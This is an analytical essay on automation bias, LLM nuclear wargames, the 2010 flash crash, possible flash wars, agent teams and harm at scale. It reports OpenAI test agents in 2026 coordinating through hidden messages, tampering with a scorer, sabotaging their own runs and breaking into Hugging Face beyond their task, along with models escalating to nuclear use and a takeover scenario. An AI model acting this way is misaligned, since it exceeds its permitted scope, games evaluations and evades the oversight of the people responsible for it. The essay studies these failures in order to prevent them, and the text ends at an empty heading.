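How often people defer to machines depends a good deal on who they are and what they are doing. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and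 suggests that its effect depends on the task.

Studies of soldiers are rarer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group took the same test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the comparison included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

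Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimated rates in rounds where the AI was wrong were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to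 the public.

Both groups failed to switch to a correct AI answer in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues count these failures as algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The number of trials they report is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

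The cadets' results are encouraging, although the experiment can't show that their training caused the difference. The task also protected participants from automation bias, because they looked at the aircraft themselves and committed to an answer before receiving the machine's output. Officers in a warning centre usually start with the machine's output, and they cannot see the missiles.

A larger military study found even less deference. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI system used for military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed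 information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

These experiments count against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. They are weaker evidence about how someone would act after using a system for months and finding it right nearly every time. Overruling a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the computers on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. In 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop.

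People may also follow a machine because their superiors have told them to. Messmer repeats reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified targets in Gaza, had too little time to verify its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, an operator who approved a doubtful target might not have been biased. Commanders would have settled many of the operators' decisions in advance by choosing how much doubt was acceptable.

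Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about bias. Under the law of war, armies may attack lawful targets but don't have to attack all of them, and they have often held back partly because they lacked the means. If AI removes that limit, officers could approve each strike carefully and lawfully and still cause far more destruction than before. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky does not know whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without AI.

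### Language models in the role of leaders

Other research takes the human out altogether. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

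Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of the games. The models differed more in how far they went beyond signals:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
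| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate, and Gemini made it. Both of GPT-5.2's came from the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

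The models made these choices when the simulation gave them a leader's role and a contest to win, so the results do not show what a human leader would do with a model's advice. The leader might ignore it, ask for alternatives or become more cautious because it sounded reckless. A model might also respond differently if asked to set out the options instead of choosing one. Testing the effect of AI advice would require people to play the leaders, some with the advice and others without it.

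The study suggests two problems to look for in such a test. A model might seem cautious in ordinary use but recommend escalation when a user mentions a deadline, and many users would mention one in a crisis. If a model that never chooses a concession also drew up a leader's list of options, the list might not include one. Payne's games do not show how likely either problem is.

### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

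The most direct challenge to these worries, published in AI Frontiers in June 2026, is that using nuclear weapons will always be a matter of politics and war, and that political leaders will neither give the decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgment. On this view, elected leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they are unlikely to let it choose a nuclear war, and Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control because neither would have considered anything else.

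The argument requires only that leaders be confident and want to keep power, not that they be wise. A democratic leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would face a public outcry in a country where only 3 per cent of people think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

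AI Frontiers adds that armed forces have little military reason to automate nuclear decisions. AI helps them hit moving targets quickly and repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Automation also faces technical obstacles, because nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a system on and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. Scharre and Depp agree that nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon for now.

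This is a strong argument against handing the launch decision to AI. Cold War history supports part of it, since the best evidence is that Soviet commanders rejected a fully automatic trigger. But Eisenhower delegated launch authority in advance, and Soviet leaders automated much of their retaliation system. Both did so in secret, and voters cannot punish a leader for a policy they don't know about.

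The argument is weaker for advice. People can follow advice against their own judgment only if they have already formed one. A president choosing a judge can read the candidates' opinions, talk to them and take weeks to decide, but a president who hears that missiles are coming has no separate way to check. Believing the warning would not feel like deferring to a machine. If AI had helped produce it, the president might not know, because an officer would deliver it, saying that confidence was high. Public distrust of AI therefore offers little protection in this case.

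AI Frontiers recognises much of this danger, warning that AI can feed false information to leaders, that leaders may misunderstand what their own systems can do, and that new weapons leave less time to decide. It concludes that people, not AI, will start any nuclear war. This is probably right about who would give the order, but it leaves open how much choice they would have.

Requiring human approval for a nuclear launch guarantees that someone has the authority to refuse, and if the alarm is false, refusing would prevent the war. But that person may have almost no time to decide and may know only what the software has selected. A leader could then have full formal power over the launch but no good reason to depart from the machine's assessment.

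### Better warnings and more time

AI could also improve the decision. Messmer argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis if it analysed sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people do. In Barrett and colleagues' model, an American president with 3.25 minutes has about a 40 per cent chance of facing an unresolved alarm. If AI halved the average time officers need to resolve an alarm, without making mistakes, that chance would fall to about 16 per cent.

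*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or spot unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors might be especially valuable, because technical faults caused several past false alarms.

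Nuclear crises are rare, so there is little relevant data to train AI on, and data from a crisis might look quite unlike peacetime data. Mennesson and Harjani add that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that a system ignored certain threats, and that people might not notice until a crisis. Agahi points out that recognising a launch is easier than working out what it means. A system could correctly identify a missile but fail to recognise that it was part of a test.

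Much depends on whether AI gives officers another check or replaces the checks they have. In June 1980 officers recognised a false alarm partly because different command centres saw different numbers. Software that flagged such conflicts would have helped them, but software that combined all the data into one picture might have hidden the conflict. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is now exploring ways to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources. If done badly, this could reduce the number of false alarms but make the remaining ones much more convincing.

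The president also might not get the minutes that AI saves. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to steer around sensors and defences, could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Governments might also use faster analysis to prepare a faster response. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* suggests that AI could speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

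### Making human control operational

Several proposals in 2026 try to make the general promise more specific. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. These are regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviews could make: that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment is central to decisions.

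In November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Agreement will be difficult if governments see AI as a race. The US delegation opposed a separate UN resolution on military AI, objecting to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

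Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have suggested stricter rules for strikes in conventional war that rely on AI recommendations. The law could presume such a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Neither rule depends on how carefully an officer reviews the recommendation. Shereshevsky concedes that a high-value target would be hard to define, and that a defending army might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

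AI Frontiers argues that measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons are largely symbolic. It favors government regulation of hypersonic weapons instead, which would preserve decision time whether or not AI was involved. The two approaches are compatible, because a leader needs both time and trustworthy information. A fail-safe review would do little for a president with no time to think, and extra minutes are of limited use if every source of information depends on the same faulty software.

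A useful review would need to measure how well people and machines perform together. Inspectors who confirm only that an officer must approve each warning will not know whether that officer catches 99 per cent of false alarms or 90 per cent. They could find out by inserting false alarms into exercises, with and without the AI system, and counting how many the officers approve. They could also check whether officers can still see the original sensor data and whether commanders punish those who reject a warning that might have been real.

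Exercises cannot fully reproduce the fear and expectation of attack in a real crisis, so they would probably overstate how well people perform. They would also test only one country's systems. No government is likely to let a rival examine its nuclear software, so neither side could learn in advance how their systems would react to each other.

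## Automated systems acting on each other

Inspectors can test whether an automated system does what its designers intended, but not how it will behave when it meets another system whose rules they have never seen. If each system reacts to the other, the outcome depends on both sets of rules, and perhaps nobody knows both. The best-documented example comes from financial markets, where exchanges record every order.

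### The crash of 6 May 2010

At about 2:40 on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices suddenly fell by 9 per cent. Shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, and the episode became known as the flash crash.

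Investors had been nervous all day. Economic news from Europe was getting worse, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), written by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. A large investment firm then began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract, traded in Chicago, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

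Its trader used a program to sell the contracts, rather than selling them as a block, handing the job to a broker or managing the sale personally. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

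High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes, then sold them aggressively over the next three. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sped up. WatersTechnology reports that for another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts among themselves, because few other investors wanted them.

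A simplified calculation shows when such a rule makes the program's own sales grow. Suppose traders exchange *V* contracts in one minute, so the program sells 0.09*V* in the next, and each contract it sells changes hands *r* times within that minute. The program's sales then produce 0.09*rV* contracts of trading. If *r* is 5, this is 0.45*V*, and the effect dies away. If *r* is 12, it is 1.08*V*, and the program sells 8 per cent more each minute even if there is no trading beyond what its own sales generate. The threshold is about 11. Fast traders could push *r* above it just by trading with one another, even if they didn't know the program existed.

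The Chicago exchange had an automatic safeguard that paused trading when there were too few orders to keep prices steady. It stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. In that time traders placed, changed and cancelled orders, buyers came back, and the price began to rise.

Some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had switched several of them to a slower form of trading, but orders for them moved to other exchanges that did not have to slow down. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, found that shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent while E-mini prices were already recovering. Nasdaq, another exchange, announced it would cancel all trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the market.

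### The dispute over the cause

Staff of the two federal market regulators concluded that the large sale had set off the crash. Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) quotes the company as saying that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

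CME Group told regulators that its markets had functioned properly, and counted 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day. The 75,000-contract sale was about 1.3 per cent of that total, but it was nearly 5 per cent of the 1.6 million contracts traded in the hour that included the crash, and all of it was in one direction.

Suspicion also fell on the fast traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared records of individual trades on 6 May with those of the previous three days. They found that the most active fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is good evidence that their programs did not malfunction or suddenly switch to predatory trading. But their usual pattern of buying for a few minutes and then selling again, which can steady a calm market, can also deepen a fall when nobody else is buying.

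In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, as this practice is called, but spoofers want to profit from small price movements, not to bring down the market. Chilton had concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems right. The explanations are compatible, since a big sale can start a fall that other programs make worse in a market already short of buyers.

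Judged by the five questions, the trader who started the selling program had a moment to choose, the authority to sell differently and enough time. Choosing another method might well have prevented this crash. But the trader did not know the stakes and could not predict how thousands of other programs would respond. Like Eisenhower when he signed his instructions, the trader chose a rule that then ran in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

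### A race between two programs

In 2019 the trading firm Emergent wanted its programs to always have the largest quote in the market for Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates. The trader with the largest quote could learn of price moves a tiny fraction of a second before its nearest rival. Another firm wanted the same thing, and if Emergent offered to trade 2,000 contracts, Daily Maverick (2019) reports, that firm's program would offer 2,010 a split second later. The two firms' programs kept outbidding each other until they reached a maximum size, then dropped down and started again, several times a second.

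Both programs did exactly what their owners wanted, but the harm fell on everyone else. Osipovich (2019) reports in *Futures Exchange Reins In Runaway Trading Algorithms* that the volume of data from this market rose tenfold in two months and strained trading systems. The exchange took emergency measures, introduced a $10,000 fine for traders who sent too many messages, and threatened to disconnect repeat offenders. A limit on the size of quotes had kept each race short, but only the exchange could make racing unprofitable.

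### Flash war

Military analysts, including Paul Scharre, have asked whether armed forces could experience something like a flash crash. In a "flash war", automated weapons or cyber systems on two sides would react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalated before any commander could step in. Each side would keep its software secret, so nobody could test the systems together beforehand.

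Automated systems could escalate a conflict even if neither side programmed them to. For example, two navies might instruct their drones to answer any attack with equal force, but both sides' sensors might overestimate incoming fire by 20 per cent. If one side fires a single shot, the other measures it as 1.2 shots and fires 1.2 in return, which the first side measures as 1.44. After each side has replied ten times, the latest reply is about 38 times as large as the opening shot, even though every reply equalled the attack that the sensors measured.

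A little restraint would reverse this escalation. If both sides answered with 80 per cent of the force they counted, each reply would be 0.96 times the last, and the exchange would fade out. One side could even do this alone by answering with 60 per cent while the other kept matching the force it counted. But that side would have to plan to respond with less force than it received, and it could not choose a safe percentage without knowing how the enemy's software worked.

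War differs from markets in several ways, some of which make it more dangerous. An exchange can stop all trading in its own contracts because every trader has to go through it. Two countries at war have no such body above them, and a government that paused its own weapons would have to trust that the enemy's had stopped too. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel absurd trades the next day. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, who help to end a crash. Fear and exhaustion may make governments back down, but a burst of destruction is just as likely to make them angry.

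Other differences make a flash war less likely. Programs already do much of the trading in big markets, acting in fractions of a second without human approval. Ships, aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, and their supply is limited. Traders lose money if they hesitate, whereas a government usually loses little by requiring an officer's approval before its forces fire on another state. Cyber weapons and missile defences are the most likely exceptions, because speed matters most there.

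The argument is therefore weak as a prediction that machines will fight a whole war, particularly a nuclear one, before anyone notices, but much stronger as a prediction of a short clash at sea or in computer networks. Human decisions could still turn such a clash into a nuclear war, because leaders would learn that fighting had begun without knowing why, and warning officers would be more inclined to believe the next alarm.

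### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running software and choosing its next step from the results. Nobody writes out its rules, as programmers do for a trading program. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work on a practice target in isolation from the others. It had to exploit a particular weakness in the target and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another, 93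 per cent were among these 198.

The research organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages where others could read them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had started out completely separate. Before the visit, one investigator had thought that all the activity might stem from a single initial agent, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

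The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got it and fail them for cheating. They organised large projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and some deliberately ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the others. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so these efforts could not have improved their scores.

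METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in getting at or learning about the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 helping their peers or the group. The counts overlap because an agent could have several motives.

One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others took over as coordinators once the attack began. But participation grew mostly through imitation. When one agent showed that it was possible to get in, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

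METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. One noticed exposed passwords, considered reporting them and decided that this was not its task. A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, although it had helped start the attack.

The figures for communication and participation are fairly solid, since METR had most of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The motives are less certain because METR relied on AI models to classify them and had no time to check the results carefully. Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that this model was responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information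 from the report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had already published.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to somebody else. They call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in groups of AI agents that share one goal and have no reason to compete.

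In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average of $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

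Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager split the work among eight programmers. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

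More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to weigh page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who tested one agent, or even one team on one task, could not have predicted how a team would do on the other task.

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They tended to complete their own module and to ignore, excuse or pass on problems outside it.

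If these three behaviours explain the gap, a statistical comparison of only the runs in which agents behaved alike should remove most of it. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team | Advantage after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
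| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The lead seems to have helped by making sure that someone tested the program and fixed it. The document made every agent more cautious but did not make testing more common. Together, the lead and the document were the most reliable remedy in both tasks. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

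The explanation is well supported for the sepsis task. For the recommender, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model, so other causes probably contributed. The experiment also treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as correct, and covers only one company's models.

In both the sepsis teams and the Hugging Face case, agents noticed that something was wrong and left it alone. The programmers in the sepsis teams kept too strictly to their own tasks. The hacking agents in the Hugging Face case strayed far outside theirs, and each could see hundreds of others doing the same thing, but the few that thought of telling a human found reasons not to.

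### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people who need the same limited resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings:

- researchers share a budget for computing
- programmers share a queue for adding their changes to a project before a deadline
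- urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic
- friends share a food order or a booking

In each, Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. These are the results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, success means that the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a place got a new one.

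| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers' queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

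The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. With orders and bookings, other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed it before the message arrived. Messaging did not always help, and Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better when they had to rely on shared notes instead.

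The remedies that worked also depended on the task. Adding an agent to direct the others improved the use of the computing budget at every team size. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, but blocking checkout while messages were unread helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, the agents honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of them with the block and 45.5 per cent without it. At the clinic, firmer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's.

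These harms are small, and the scenarios forced the agents to compete. But the agents were not hostile, and a single agent could usually do the same task better. The loss came from dividing the work among agents that each saw only part of the problem.

Agents can also fail together because they are too alike. In a traffic experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to keep avoiding the emptier road, which made the whole group worse off. People who received the same warning varied more. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, while no agent did.

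*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test that isolates the cause of the underuse. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity, and each agent's instructions included a number. The experimenters used the same set of numbers throughout, but gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and different numbers in others. In two of the models, the groups with different numbers used much more of the capacity, even though agents chose each service about equally often either way. Examining the agents individually would therefore not have revealed the problem.

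### Whether a machine's choice is a decision point

During the break-in, one of OpenAI's agents planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that its instructions covered only the practice target. According to OpenAI, it paused until another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

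This looks a lot like a decision. The agent had six minutes in which it could have stopped. It knew that the action was probably forbidden, though it may have had little idea of the consequences. It had the ability to attack but no authority to do so, like an officer who bypasses the locks on a missile. The case is weakest on the fifth question, because with hundreds of others involved, one agent's refusal probably would not have prevented the break-in, and the agents that withdrew did not stop it.

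There are good reasons to doubt that the agent chose in the way a person does. Its written reasoning may be an incomplete guide to what caused its behaviour. Its persistence came partly from training, in which OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar cheating. It also can't be punished or held accountable in any ordinary sense. But it was quite unlike Perimeter's sensors, which respond only to a flash or a shock wave, because arguments changed what these agents did. One agent's objection stopped the plan to email a stranger, and one agent's "GO" overcame another's scruples.

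A decision point is defined as a choice by a person or a body of people, so an AI's choice does not qualify. Whether an AI can really choose matters less here than the purpose of a decision point. People find it reassuring that nuclear war needs a president's order because a president is a human being who has reasons to avoid a catastrophe and whom other people can question, persuade or remove. A machine's choice offers that protection only if the machine acts on the same concerns and people can still correct it.

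The distinction is clearest in the scenario that many AI researchers fear most, in which a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, takes control from humanity. Such an AI might choose when to act, understand exactly what it was doing and have all the time it needed. If it acted alone, it could prevent the disaster by choosing not to act. The catastrophe would then involve a deliberate choice, as Schelling's remark about decisions causing war would suggest, but no human would have made it. People would have made their decisions earlier, when they trained the system, released it or gave it access to something important.

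The Hugging Face incident was an attempt by agents to cheat on a test, not a takeover, and METR found that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans. But it does show that a choice made by machines need not come from any single one of them. A future group of agents could cause far greater harm without any of them intending it.

### Attribution and prevention

OpenAI describes the attack as including "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate, but several earlier decisions by people allowed it. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have and did not switch on the monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

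OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. If the estimate is roughly right, some people had the authority and time to prevent the attack but did not fully understand the danger. That makes the break-in easier to attribute than the flash crash, where the seller, the fast traders and the exchanges belonged to different organisations and none could see everything that was happening.

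Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Civil claims can rest on carelessness, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

The most useful lesson of 2010 for prevention is that a pause must cover every system that can spread the trouble. A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini because one exchange controlled all trading in it, but when one exchange slowed trading in a share, orders went to other exchanges. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in serious cases.

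An automatic stop is the reverse of a fail-deadly system, because it halts when there is doubt. It suits a laboratory, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but would be much less suitable for air defence, because an enemy who learned how to trigger it could switch off the defences before an attack.

Developers also need to test agents in groups, with the same mix of models and shared information they will encounter in use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones and how those motives arose. Such records would help show which combinations of agents cause trouble, as an exchange's trading records did after the crash.

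It is harder to make someone responsible for a whole group of agents when the agents don't all belong to one company. A firm can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, and an exchange can fine traders whose programs race each other. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that groups of agents often form without anyone planning them, as when several people's assistants use the same booking system. Nobody can then appoint a lead, and each owner can truthfully say that their own agent did its job.

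## Harm spread across many ordinary deployments

Several people's assistants affect what each other can do when they share a booking system, but AI products can also cause widespread harm without interacting. If a company releases a product to an enormous number of people, a small share of them may be harmed even when everyone uses it separately and as intended.

### A small rate and a large number

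The expected number of people harmed is the number of users, *N*, multiplied by the share who come to harm, *p*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm in a given week:

1,200,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 12,000 people a week

The other 99.999 per cent would notice nothing wrong.

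Developers would probably miss a rate this low before release. If they tested the product on 10,000 people for a week, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm. They would need about 300,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case might look like a coincidence.

Harm from an AI product is even harder to detect if the same harm also has other causes. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in any given week without using the product. Among 1.2 billion people, that makes 1.2 million crises a week, and the product raises the total by only 1 per cent. A doctor who treated some of the extra patients could not tell them from the rest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would have to compare two groups of about 160 million people each. OpenAI has enough users for that, but it would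 also need to know which of them had a crisis, and most crises happen offline.

### One model behind many products

Many companies build products on a model that another company trained, so an error in the model can appear in all of them. Suppose ten lenders use software that wrongly rejects one sound applicant in ten. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject a given sound applicant is one in ten billion. That chance rises to one in ten if the lenders all use the same model and the same information.

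The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases. With separate models, an applicant wrongly rejected by one lender can almost always borrow from another, but with a shared model, a tenth of the sound applicants cannot borrow anywhere. No lender could detect this from its own records, because its error rate would be the same either way. Real products would fall in between, because companies add their own data and instructions.

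A shared model also makes errors easier to correct, since one fix can reach every product. But a small change by its developer can affect hundreds of millions of people within days, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### The flattering update of April 2025

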